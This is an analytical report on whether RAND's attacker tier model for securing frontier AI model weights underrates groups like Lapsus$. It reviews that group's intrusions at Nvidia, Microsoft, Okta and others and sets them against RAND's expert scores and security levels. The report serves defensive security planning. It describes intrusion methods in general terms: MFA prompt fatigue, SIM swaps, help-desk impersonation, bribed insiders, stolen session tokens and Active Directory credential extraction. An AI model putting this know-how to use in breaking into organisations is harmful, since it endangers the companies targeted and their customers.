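# What the Lapsus$ campaign implies for attacker tier models at frontier AI developers

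## What is an attacker tier model, and who were Lapsus$?

An attacker tier model is a scheme for ranking attackers, usually by resources and skill, and setting a level of defence for each rank. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, often plan their security this way. They decide which kind of attacker an AI model should be protected against, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, and choose defences to match.

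Lapsus$ was a small extortion group, including some teenagers, that attacked dozens of companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. Its victims included Nvidia, Microsoft and a contractor of the login company Okta. The main account of the group is the 2023 *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that examined major cyber incidents. A tier model that ranks attackers by staff and money would probably put Lapsus$ far below any intelligence service, yet the group obtained source code from some of the world's best-defended companies. Tier models may therefore underrate such attackers and leave AI developers who rely on them exposed.

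### What there is to steal

Security planners worry most about a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what an AI model can do. The research organisation RAND (2024) built its tier model around weights because they embody the computing power, data and improvements in method that make training expensive. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. A thief avoids these costs but needs computing power to run the stolen model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights.

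Stealing weights means copying them, and SecurityWeek points out that a capable intruder can enter, copy the file and leave unnoticed. A developer can reset a stolen password but can't revoke stolen weights, because the copy runs on any suitable computers without the developer's involvement. The developer can't monitor how people use the copy or enforce limits on it. Once somebody posts a copy online, guarding the remaining ones serves no purpose. RAND counted at least one such leak, and arguably two, by 2024 involving a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

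Most companies can detect a break-in, contain it and recover. Detecting a theft of model weights helps only if the copying isn't finished, so AI developers have to rely far more on keeping the relevant attackers out.

### How a tier model works

No set of defences stops every attacker, and the strongest ones are expensive and restrict how people work. A developer therefore has to decide which attackers it means to stop. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's newest application of the attacker tier model, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ask what security an organisation would probably need to protect a certain asset against an adversary of a certain capability, and they leave the choice of adversary to the organisation.

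RAND studied the theft of model weights with the help of 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers' operations into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, ranging from an amateur's $1,000 attempt to a state's top-priority operation. It then listed 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, including deceiving an employee, exploiting outdated software and staging an armed break-in. For each method and tier, the experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company.

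RAND used those scores to assign defences to five security levels, SL1 to SL5. If a method scores above 1 for some tier, the measures against it belong in the security level with the same number and in every level above. For example, if amateurs can plausibly trick an employee out of a password, protection against that belongs in SL1, and even a developer preparing for spies must have it. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three lower tiers and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer worried only about criminals can leave them aside. RAND adjusted the resulting lists of defences by expert judgement and offered them as a starting point for security teams rather than a compliance standard.

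RAND acknowledged a drawback of this procedure. Attackers differ in funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access, but the model combines these into one scale on which each tier can do everything the tier below can. An attacker who is strong in one respect and weak in the others doesn't fit neatly into any tier. RAND advised finding the tier that fits best and adapting the defences where the real threat differs.

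An attacker tier model gives developers a common vocabulary. Several developers have promised to tighten security as their models become more dangerous, but a regulator cannot judge such a promise without some idea of which attackers the security is meant to stop. RAND worried that security teams left to themselves could have very different ideas of what security is adequate. That is tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but much less so when a theft could harm the public.

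### Getting in with somebody else's login

An identity attack is an intrusion that uses a real person's login or account, obtained by theft, deception or purchase. The Cyber Safety Review Board found weaknesses in how organisations handled identities and access across all the cases it studied.

Many of these attacks begin with a stolen password. An employee may type it into a fake copy of the company's login page, or malicious software on a home or work computer may collect it. Attackers can also buy stolen logins in bulk, or buy access to a network from criminals known as initial access brokers, who have already broken in. The Board concluded that, because of this market, people with little skill could start an attack for a few thousand dollars and use it effectively even against well-defended organisations.

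Most large companies use multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. How much it helps depends on the type. Codes sent by text message can be stolen through a SIM swap, in which an attacker has the victim's number moved to another SIM card by deceiving or bribing phone company staff or taking over their accounts. The codes then arrive on the attacker's phone. Another common type sends a prompt to the employee's phone to approve or reject. Attackers sent these prompts repeatedly, sometimes late at night, until the employee approved one. In a few cases, they posed as the help desk in a chat and told the employee to accept.

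Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a FIDO hardware key, removes this weakness because the employee has no code to read out or pass on. The Board found these keys the most resilient option. But attackers can still exploit the reset procedure that every company needs for employees who lose a key or forget a password. They phoned support desks, posed as such an employee, answered the security questions with details they had researched, and asked for a reset. One organisation responded by checking faces over video before resetting anyone's MFA.

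Social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access, works on contractors as well as staff. Large companies outsource customer support, data entry and some software work to firms whose workers need access to the client's systems. One firm may serve many clients, and those clients often have little say over its security. The Board noted that companies did not always include these firms in their risk planning.

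Several of the groups paid employees or contractors to hand over passwords, approve MFA prompts or carry out actions themselves. Lapsus$ advertised publicly for such insiders and offered as much as $20,000 a week for SIM swaps at phone companies.

None of this requires a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. An attacker needs a flaw to get past a control that would otherwise block them, but with a valid login the control lets them in as designed. Defenders also have a harder time spotting the intruder afterwards, because the records look like those of an employee signing in and opening files. Once inside, the attackers looked for credentials with more access and often found them left in spreadsheets, chat messages and code repositories.

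Lapsus$ did exploit software flaws, mostly after gaining entry. One security company told the Board that 40 to 60% of the group's compromises involved exploiting Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts and their permissions. But every flaw that the Board learned of, across all the groups it studied, was already well known and had a fix available. An undetected zero-day is always possible, but it would matter little given how well the cheaper methods worked. Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, made the same point in *Cyber Safety Review Board's examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (Joyce, 2023), describing the group's methods as low-cost techniques that anyone could repeat.

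### The group

As of April 2022, Lapsus$ had 8 to 10 known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil. By some accounts it formed from two earlier groups, Cyberteam and Recursion Team. Analysts began tracking it under its own name between September and December 2021, when it attacked South American targets before turning to international companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board received no evidence of a link to any state or political body.

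Several members were juveniles. City of London police arrested seven people in March 2022 and charged two teenagers on 1 April. Between the arrests and the charges, the group announced that it was "back from vacation" and posted newly stolen data. A researcher told the Board that one member had been writing about network break-ins on forums at age 11 or 12. In 2023 a court found that an 18-year-old from Oxford had belonged to the group, and Lanterman (2023) reports that the teenager had leaked clips of an unreleased video game while on bail.

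The group's motives are less clear. Lapsus$ said that it wanted only money, but it rarely followed up on its demands for payment. The FBI told the Board that it had found no evidence of anyone paying a ransom, although other experts said that some victims had paid. Researchers suggested notoriety, amusement and ideology as further motives. Ideology might explain the attack on Brazil's health ministry in December 2021, since chats attributed to the group showed fierce opposition to the country's pandemic policies. The group also polled tens of thousands of followers on its public channel on Telegram, a messaging service, about whom to attack next. A defender who assumed that criminals choose targets for profit would have had trouble predicting targets chosen this way.

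Attribution is a weakness in this evidence, because Lapsus$ overlapped with other groups in members and methods, and experts disagreed about who had done what. The Board therefore studied the whole cluster and did not try to attribute each attack to a particular group. Some victims declined to take part. The findings describe a class of attacker well and Lapsus$ alone somewhat less well, which is acceptable here because a tier model also describes classes of attacker.

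Lapsus$ appears to have gone quiet after September 2022, which the FBI attributed to the arrests, but its name and methods remained in use. Krebs on Security's *Meet Rey, the Admin of ‘Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters’* (2025) describes a successor that draws on Lapsus$ and two other groups, Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters. In 2025 it used deceptive phone calls to gain access to corporate data and offered insiders a share of any ransom. Two key members of Scattered Spider pleaded guilty in June 2026 over an attack on London's transport authority, according to Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider* coverage. A month later, a group using the Lapsus$ name announced its retirement, as Lenta.ru's *Группировка Lapsus$* (2026) reported, though its claims of large ransoms have no independent support. Phone deception has continued. The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New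 INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026) reported in November that a set of attackers previously associated with ShinyHunters was still active.

### Two claims about tier models

Critics of tier models can draw two different charges from this record, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The first criticism is that tier models rank attackers like Lapsus$ too low, because a small group using cheap methods can achieve what the models expect only of a higher tier. The Lapsus$ break-ins partly support this criticism, but a low rank is not necessarily a mistake. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged social engineering and the use of exposed credentials feasible even for OC1, the weakest tier, because these methods depend more on the defender's failures than on the attacker's skill. They were considering the theft of algorithmic insights (the methods and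 design knowledge that make AI models better or cheaper to train), which are easier to steal than model weights.

When the target is model weights, the difficult steps come after initial access. RAND scored a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several other steps remained. A tier model could therefore be right that an amateur can gain initial access but wrong about how far a determined group of amateurs will get after that, and the charge depends on this second estimate.

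The second charge is that developers who use the model neglect basic defences while preparing for attacks by states. RAND's scheme does not permit this, because each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The charge must therefore be that developers give their money and attention to the impressive threats anyway. Lapsus$'s victims show that an organisation can have a large security budget and still have weak logins, and the Board found that expensive software for protecting computers did little against social engineering. But the Board did not trace those weaknesses to any ranking of attackers, so these cases cannot show that tier models cause the neglect. Only AI developers' own promises and security records could show that.

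If the ranking is wrong, RAND and others should change the scale. But if the ranking is sound and developers skip the lower levels, a better scale will not help, and somebody has to check that the hardware keys and help-desk procedures are in place.

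## What did Lapsus$ take from Nvidia, Microsoft and Okta?

Lapsus$ copied source code from Nvidia and Microsoft, and it used a contractor's computer to look into the accounts of two Okta customers. Whether tier models rank such a group too low depends more on how far it got after logging in than on how well known its victims were. How far it got is hard to establish, because Lapsus$ had reason to exaggerate its access to build a reputation, and its victims had reason to play it down to reassure customers.

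### Nvidia

Nvidia designs graphics chips, including many that AI developers use for training. At the London trial of two teenagers in 2023, prosecutors said Lapsus$ attacked the company on 15 February 2022 by taking over contractors' accounts (Insurance Journal, 2023). Gulf News' *Two teens accused of masterminding hacks on Grand Theft Auto and Uber* reports that there were two accounts. Nvidia discovered the intrusion on 23 February, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2022), so the group may have had access for about eight days.

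A stolen login was apparently not enough to connect to Nvidia's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection that staff use to reach internal systems from outside. In a public message quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2022), Lapsus$ wrote that Nvidia let a computer connect only if the company's device management system had enrolled it. If that is right, the group must have enrolled a machine of its own.

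Nvidia confirmed the theft in a statement on 1 March but did not say how much was taken. Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident* quotes the company saying the attacker "took employee credentials and some NVIDIA proprietary information" and had begun to leak it. Nvidia had found no ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and expected no disruption to its business. It did not list any systems the intruders had failed to reach.

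The one-terabyte figure comes from the attackers. Prosecutors later told the jury that the group had stolen as much as a terabyte, but press reports of the trial don't explain how prosecutors measured it. The jury found the older defendant liable on every charge, including the Nvidia attack. That finding is good evidence of who took part, but weaker evidence of how much data the group copied.

Lapsus$ published less than the terabyte it claimed, and sources disagree about how much. The Cyber Safety Review Board put it at about 150 gigabytes, in an entry that doesn't name the company but has footnotes pointing to Nvidia. Insurance Journal gives 80 gigabytes. *NVIDIA cyberattack affects employee, company information* (Henriquez, 2022) reports that the group leaked the material in parts, the first of which included 20 gigabytes of source code, so the two totals may cover different releases.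 By either figure, at most 15% of the claimed terabyte became public. The group may have had the rest and not published it, or may never have had it.

The leak included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which computers use to check that a program comes from the developer it names. Both had expired, but criminals still used them to sign malware, as ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reported.

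Lapsus$ made unusual demands of Nvidia in return for its silence. It told the company to remove a limit that slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, and to make its graphics drivers open source. When Nvidia did not comply, the group offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million and a share of the proceeds. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not establish whether anyone bought it.

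Nvidia said that after discovering the breach it strengthened its network, hired incident responders and told the police. Lapsus$ claimed that Nvidia also retaliated by connecting to the group's machine through the device management system and encrypting the stolen files. By the group's account, it already had a backup, so the encryption came too late to help. Nvidia declined to comment on this to KrebsOnSecurity, which leaves Lapsus$ as the only source for the claim.

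US officials at first feared that the attack came from Russia because it coincided with the build-up to the invasion of Ukraine, two of them told Bloomberg at the time. They soon learned otherwise from the group's boasts on Telegram. An attacker's tier is evidently hard to judge from the intrusion alone, so a company that plans one response for criminals and another for spies may not know which to use.

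### Microsoft

Lapsus$ announced in March 2022 that it had broken into Microsoft. On 22 March, Microsoft (2022) published a report on the group, which it called DEV-0537. Microsoft's investigators had found one compromised account, which gave "limited access". They said the intruders' activity had not involved any customer's code or data.

Microsoft did not explain how the group took over that account, except to say that the methods matched those it had seen elsewhere. The methods Microsoft lists include using stolen passwords, paying insiders, and searching public code repositories for passwords that developers had left there by mistake. The group also bought or stole session tokens, which keep a user signed in. Someone who copies a token can often continue the user's session without entering a password or passing MFA.

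The group published about 37 gigabytes of source code from more than 250 Microsoft projects. The Board took this figure from a press report, and Microsoft neither confirmed nor disputed it in its report. According to KrebsOnSecurity, Lapsus$ was downloading Microsoft's code repositories in alphabetical order when the company cut it off. That would explain why the leak contained code for Azure, Bing and Cortana, and it suggests that time limited what the group could copy more than any barrier inside the network did.

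Lapsus$ ran out of time partly because it boasted of the break-in while it was still downloading. Microsoft's threat intelligence work had already led it to investigate the account, and the public announcement made its staff move faster and interrupt the theft. A quieter thief would probably have taken more, but it is hard to say how much more because the investigation was already under way.

Microsoft played down the loss, saying that it does not rely on keeping its code secret and that seeing the code creates no additional risk. This is a respectable principle in software security, though Microsoft also had an interest in citing it after the theft. An AI developer could not make the same claim about stolen weights.

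### Okta

Okta sells login services that companies use to verify their employees' identities and control what they can access, which makes it an attractive target for attackers who want to get into those companies. The intruders got in through Sitel, a firm that supplied Okta with customer support workers.

Okta's security team received an alert at 23:18 UTC on 20 January 2022 after someone in an unfamiliar location tried to add a new password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The attempt failed because the engineer did not accept the MFA prompt. Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after the alert, then passed technical details to Sitel, which hired a forensic firm.

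However, the attackers had also gained remote control of the engineer's computer, which Sitel owned and managed and which was already logged in to Okta. In its March account of the incident, Okta (2022) compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop that its owner has left open in a coffee shop. The MFA prompt protected the account against new logins but did not stop someone from using a session the engineer had already opened.

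Okta did not learn this for two months. The forensic firm finished its work on 28 February, and Okta received a summary from Sitel on 17 March. The summary did not include the screenshots the attackers had taken, which Lapsus$ posted online on 22 March. In its first public response that day, Okta (2022) described an "unsuccessful attempt" to compromise an engineer's account and said nobody had breached its service. It soon told 366 customers, about 2.5% of the total, that the intrusion might have affected them.

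The figure of 366 was an upper limit on the number of customers affected. The forensic firm had found that the attackers were in Sitel's systems at some point between 16 and 21 January. Okta therefore searched more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose account any Sitel worker had opened in those five days with SuperUser, Okta's internal support tool. Most of those visits were presumably ordinary support work, but Okta could not yet identify the exceptions.

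Okta's concluding report in April (Okta, 2022) cited a second forensic investigation, by a firm Okta had hired. It found that the attackers had actively controlled one computer for 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January. In that time they opened the accounts of two customers and saw some information in Slack and Jira, which Okta's staff used for messages and for tracking tasks. The number of affected customers had fallen from a possible 366 to two.

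According to the report, the attackers did not manage to change any customer's settings, reset a password or MFA, or impersonate a customer, and they could not log in directly to any Okta account. They were also bound by the limits on the support engineer's access, which did not allow creating or deleting users, downloading customer databases or opening Okta's source code repositories. Okta did not report that the attackers took anything besides the screenshots.

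ITPro's *Okta reveals full extent of LAPSUS$ breach as hackers announce hiatus* quotes a March challenge to Okta's account, which claimed that the findings of a published outside investigation "would be very different". Okta later gave the forensic report to the customers it had first thought affected, so a few hundred companies could check its summary. The Board describes an unnamed organisation where attackers entered tools, including Slack, that contained source code and customer data, and it cites Okta's security plan as a source. The Board is probably describing the Okta intrusion in broader terms, since a tool can contain source code that an intruder never opens.

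The Board thought that the attackers' real target was Okta's customers, rather than Sitel or Okta, and called the plan a creative three-stage attack. According to Okta's evidence, the first two stages succeeded but the third achieved little. Okta ended its contract with Sitel and decided to manage every device that contractors use to access its support tools itself.

### Where the group got further

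Lapsus$ did more damage to some other organisations than to its three best-known victims. Microsoft found that the group took over the whole cloud system in some organisations. It created administrator accounts for itself, set a rule that sent it all the organisation's email, and then removed every other administrator, which locked the owners out. It often deleted systems after copying the data, and then joined the victim's crisis calls to listen to the response. According to the Board, it stole and deleted 50 terabytes of data from Brazil's health ministry.

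Such control takes more than one employee's login. Active Directory, which figured in an estimated 40 to 60% of the group's compromises, often supplied it. The directory's database holds the scrambled passwords of every user in a Windows network, and an intruder who extracts it may be able to act as any of them. Microsoft described the usual sequence:

1. The group connected to the network with an ordinary employee's account and used a free tool to list all users and groups, which indicated whose accounts had the most power.
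2. It looked for those people's passwords, or exploited unpatched flaws in internal servers.
3. With an administrator's rights, it copied the directory database using a program that comes with Windows.

None of these steps needs a secret tool, but they do take skill, so Lapsus$ had technical ability as well as persuasive callers. The 40 to 60% figure is rough, though, and covers only break-ins that had already succeeded.

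The group could also copy a lot of code once it was inside. About 12 hours after telling the other members that he had access to T-Mobile's code repositories, the group's leader posted a screenshot showing that a script had downloaded more than 30,000 of them. T-Mobile told KrebsOnSecurity that the systems held no customer or government information and that it had no evidence the intruder had "obtained anything of value". The screenshot and the statement may both be accurate if T-Mobile does not consider its source code valuable, but someone who read only the statement would not guess that the group had copied so much.

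Samsung confirmed the theft of nearly 200 gigabytes of data, including source code. Globant, a software consultancy, acknowledged a break-in after Lapsus$ published 70 gigabytes of its data, some of it belonging to clients. In the leaked chats, the group were amazed that the five-year-old token they had used against Globant still worked.

### Paid insiders

Lapsus$ advertised $20,000 a week for SIM swaps at telephone companies, the highest offer the Board recorded. The price makes sense because an insider there can help the group get into any company whose employees use that phone network.

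According to Microsoft, an insider could either share a login or install a remote-control program such as AnyDesk on a work computer and let the group take over. Either takes a few minutes and no technical skill. Microsoft also found cases in which the group had got in this way, through employees of the target or its suppliers, so the advertisements were serious.

It is less clear how much the group depended on insiders. The $20,000 is an advertised price and doesn't show what anyone received. In the week of chats that KrebsOnSecurity read, the group frequently got its first access by buying stolen logins from online markets, often for a few dollars. At that price, it had little reason to bribe employees for passwords. Insiders were probably more useful when the group needed more than a password, such as approval of an MFA prompt or a SIM swap.

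### What went wrong for Lapsus$

The same chats are the best record of the group's failures. On 19 March 2022 the group gained access to Atlas, T-Mobile's internal tool for managing customer accounts, and its leader looked up accounts linked to the FBI and the Defense Department. Those accounts carried a notice that any change needed additional checks. Other members begged him not to waste their access on government targets. He then disconnected from T-Mobile's network, which infuriated a colleague who had hoped to rob wealthy customers.

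The Board treats this as an attempt to compromise the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff, which failed because of the extra protection. The chats are a little more ambiguous, since the group may have given up without trying to get past the checks. The Board took the episode from KrebsOnSecurity's article, so the two sources are not independent.

Lapsus$ also spent days asking employees of Iqor, a customer support firm, to change the MFA settings on accounts the group had bought, but gave up when they kept refusing. It failed at an airline in the Middle East too, even though one member could phone the staff in fluent Arabic. In both cases the group had working logins but could not get its own device or MFA accepted. KrebsOnSecurity concluded that Lapsus$ had no trouble getting into employees' accounts and that enrolling a device was harder.

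Some of the group's failures came after it had stolen the data. Members kept stolen data on rented cloud servers so that police would find nothing on their home computers. The FBI seized a server holding T-Mobile's source code, which nobody had backed up. The group rushed to download the code again, but T-Mobile's systems cancelled its access token. The group's leader guessed that this was because copying 30,000 repositories four times in a day "isn't very normal".

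The Board noted that in some attacks Lapsus$ put speed before strategy and missed more valuable data. The group also wasted access, gave warning of its thefts and lost some of what it stole. This carelessness makes it difficult to generalize from its record to other attackers. A group with the same methods and more discipline might have done considerably better, and discipline doesn't require a large budget.

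### Why there is no success rate

The Board interviewed or wrote to nearly 40 organisations and individuals, including victims, security companies, researchers and police forces, and consulted about 130 public sources. But it had no power to compel anyone to answer, and some known victims declined. It also chose which organisations to approach based on what they had already disclosed publicly. Companies that disclose an attack have usually been breached, so this method tends to miss companies that kept the attackers out.

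Failed attacks leave few traces. A help-desk worker who refuses a suspicious request may not report it, and an employee who ignores a strange MFA prompt may soon forget it. A company that notices a failed attack has little reason to publicize it. Hardly anyone outside Iqor would know that Lapsus$ had failed there if not for the leaked chats, which cover one week and reached KrebsOnSecurity through an enemy of the group's leader.

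The published evidence doesn't show how many organisations Lapsus$ tried to break into, so its success rate can't be calculated. If it broke into 30, for example, the rate could be 75% (from 40 attempts) or 1% (from 3,000).

The number of successes is uncertain too. The FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA told the Board that some victims hire private investigators and never report the attack. The leaked chats suggest that Lapsus$ stole far more source code than it boasted about. The Board also left attribution open, so counting the intrusions in its review would not show how many Lapsus$ carried out.

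Even a complete list of attacks would not settle what counts as an attempt or a success. Okta first called the January incident unsuccessful, but later said the intruders had looked into two customers' accounts. An attempt could mean a single phone call or a campaign of several weeks. A caller who fails 19 times and gets in on the twentieth has a success rate of 5% per call, but has still breached the company.

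The evidence does support the more limited conclusion that a small group without state backing can use other people's logins to get into companies of this kind and copy large amounts of source code before anyone stops it. This happened at too many organisations to be a fluke. The Lapsus$ cases therefore show that such attacks are possible, but they offer little guidance on how likely an operation is to succeed, which is what RAND's experts had to judge.

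The Board's chair and deputy chair asked Congress to give it limited subpoena power, which would have let it question the victims who declined. That power would have helped the Board learn much less about the failed attacks, because companies could not hand over records they had not kept.

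## How does RAND rank attackers, and where does Lapsus$ fall?

Nobody can calculate a success rate for groups like Lapsus$, so a tier model has to rely on definitions and expert estimates. RAND's model comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), published two years after the group's best-known attacks. The researchers cite several of those attacks as examples but don't assign Lapsus$ to a tier in those passages, so placing it requires comparing its record with the definitions. The placement matters because Lapsus$ falls close to the line between the second and third tiers, where the recommended defences change a great deal.

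### Five tiers of operation

The tiers, OC1 to OC5, classify operations rather than attackers. For each tier, Nevo and colleagues describe a reference team with a certain size, budget and amount of time. An operation belongs to the lowest tier whose team could roughly match it.

| Tier | Title | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
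| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access to the target; an insider already has access |
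| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, spying, physical operations and similar fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

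The tier titles are only illustrations, and the definitions take precedence. A criminal gang isn't automatically OC3, for example. An untargeted or low-priority attack by a capable hacking group counts as OC2, so the same group can appear in different tiers at different times. The leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations that matter most to them.

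The steps between tiers are uneven. From OC2 to OC3, the team grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. Each definition is a ceiling, so OC3 covers every attacker between the two. Three friends with $20,000 and ten professionals with $1 million can both be OC3. RAND (2024) describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, so some breadth is inevitable, but OC3 is broader than its title suggests.

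The tiers are also monotonic, meaning that each one can do everything the tier below can. In OC3, this is true of the tier as a whole but not of every attacker in it, because the tier includes insiders. A disgruntled senior researcher may have no hacking skills, and so be unable to do things that a lone hacker in OC2 finds easy. Nevo and colleagues put insiders and crime syndicates in one tier because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the necessary measures overlap only in part.

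### What a score means

Each of the experts' scores represents a range for the probability of success. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, 3 means 40 to 60%, 4 means 60 to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. Each estimate is for one arbitrary operation against one arbitrary target, so a series of attempts is more likely to succeed than the score indicates.

Nevo and colleagues gave the experts several assumptions to work with:

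- The average company under attack has widely available security products, equivalent to SL1. If a method consists of defeating one particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the target has that defence.
- The probability covers whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to accept the cost and risk.
- The attacker is whichever member of the tier is best at the method in question.
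- The score describes current feasibility. For some methods, including social engineering, the researchers warned that this could change very rapidly.

Because of the third assumption, the OC3 scores combine the strengths of different attackers. One row can reflect a syndicate's skill at finding zero-days and another an insider's access, although few real attackers have both.

Eight of the 38 methods are especially relevant to Lapsus$:

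| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws that already have a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Services and equipment the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
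| Outside firms that hold or can reach the target's data (vendors) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The highest score for OC1 is 3, which only the first three methods in the table reach. Lapsus$ used all three. The experts gave a single amateur with $1,000 roughly an even chance of deceiving an employee of an average company in a way that helps the amateur get closer to the weights, so they evidently did not consider the group's main methods difficult.

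Bribery, by contrast, scores 1 for the two lowest tiers and then jumps to 4 for OC3. Bribery and extortion are the only methods of the 38 whose scores rise by three points in a single step. These scores mean that a lone professional has at most a 20% chance of succeeding with a bribe, while a crime syndicate has at least a 60% chance.

The scores for attacks through vendors, meaning outside firms that hold an organisation's data or can enter its systems, are the hardest to reconcile with what Lapsus$ did. The experts gave OC3 operations only a 20 to 40% chance of succeeding this way, yet Lapsus$ apparently entered Nvidia through contractors' accounts and reached Okta's support tools through Sitel, a customer support firm. The score may still be right, because a break-in at a vendor counts only if it helps the attacker get closer to the weights, and a customer support firm may have no route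 to them. But it would be a poor guide to the chance of getting into a company's systems at all.

The experts also agreed more on some scores than on others. They first gave their own estimates, then commented on drafts and debated the scores at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND describes the results as a rough average of the experts' opinions, and it disregarded claims that known cases directly contradicted. The experts agreed more on OC1 to OC3 than on the two state tiers, and more on digital attacks than on human intelligence and supply chains. The social engineering scores therefore have firmer support than those for bribes and vendors.

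Multiplying the scores for several methods to get the chance of a complete theft would count some obstacles twice, because each estimate already allows for the attacker's ability to carry out any earlier steps the method requires. The table also leaves out an attacker's skill at combining methods, which RAND's experts considered only when they chose the defences.

### From scores to defences

Under RAND's rule, defences against an attack start at the security level matching the lowest attacker tier in which that attack scores above 1. Zero-days score 2 at OC2, so the first measures against them are in SL2. Bribery and attacks through vendors score above 1 only from OC3, so under this rule a developer can wait until SL3 to defend against them.

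However, a method that works for one lone hacker in ten scores 1, the same as a method that never works, so the rule adds no defence against either at SL2. This is a reasonable way to keep lower levels affordable, but it makes SL2's defences depend heavily on whether the true figure for each method is below 20%.

Ten of the 38 attack methods score above 1 for OC1, 15 do for OC2, and about 30 do for OC3. The number of methods a developer has to defend against therefore roughly doubles from OC2 to OC3. If a developer wrongly places a group like Lapsus$ in OC2, it may leave out defences against about 15 methods.

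The definitions of the resulting levels become more cautious towards the top:

- SL1 should probably stop amateurs. Employees log in with a password and a code from a text message or an app, and the company logs who opens the weights.
- SL2 should probably stop most opportunistic professionals. Anyone who works with the weights, or with code that can reach them, needs a hardware key. The security team reviews suppliers and tests employees with fake phishing messages.
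- SL3 should probably stop crime syndicates and insiders. It adds an insider threat programme, strict limits on access to the weights, and two independent layers of security.
- SL4 should probably stop most standard state operations. It requires four independent layers, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.
- SL5 is a system that someone could "plausibly" claim would stop most top-priority state operations. It requires eight independent layers and, except for models in use by customers, a completely isolated network. Nevo and colleagues considered it out of reach in 2024.

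Expert judgement sometimes overrode the scores. The scoring rule would delay all vendor measures until SL3, but supplier reviews start at SL2. Hardware keys also start at SL2, although social engineering is feasible for OC1. SL1 instead relies on text messages and apps for authentication, and the researchers acknowledged that slightly more advanced deception can defeat these.

This matters for comparisons with Lapsus$, whose members got past that kind of MFA through SIM swaps and repeated prompts. The scores assume a target at SL1, so they estimate how often an attack would work before a developer improves its logins, but not afterwards.

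The experts largely agreed on the contents of SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Where RAND mentions Lapsus$

Nevo and colleagues list Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered a severe breach, citing a news report about the Lapsus$ theft. The list also includes US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme.

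RAND names Lapsus$ under social engineering, describing it as a loosely organised group with teenage members that got into Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta, Samsung and other prominent companies. It also cites both Lapsus$ and the far more sophisticated hackers behind the SolarWinds attack as proof that creative attackers can overcome some kinds of MFA. The SolarWinds attack was a supply chain operation that affected the Pentagon and other US government departments.

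The fourth example, from the discussion of supply chains, is less reliable. The researchers write that the Okta breach gave Lapsus$ access to 366 companies, but that was Okta's early upper estimate, and its final count was two. The mistake makes the group look more capable than it was, though it probably had little effect on the scores, which came from expert opinion rather than a count of incidents.

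### Placing the group in a tier

Lapsus$ had about as many known members as OC3's ten-person reference team. The Cyber Safety Review Board counted eight to ten, and ISACA's *Who is Lapsus$?*, a profile by an association of security and audit professionals, reports an FBI estimate of ten or eleven. The similar headcount suggests OC3, but the reference team consists of experienced professionals who spend months on one operation, and nobody has shown that every member of Lapsus$ worked on every attack.

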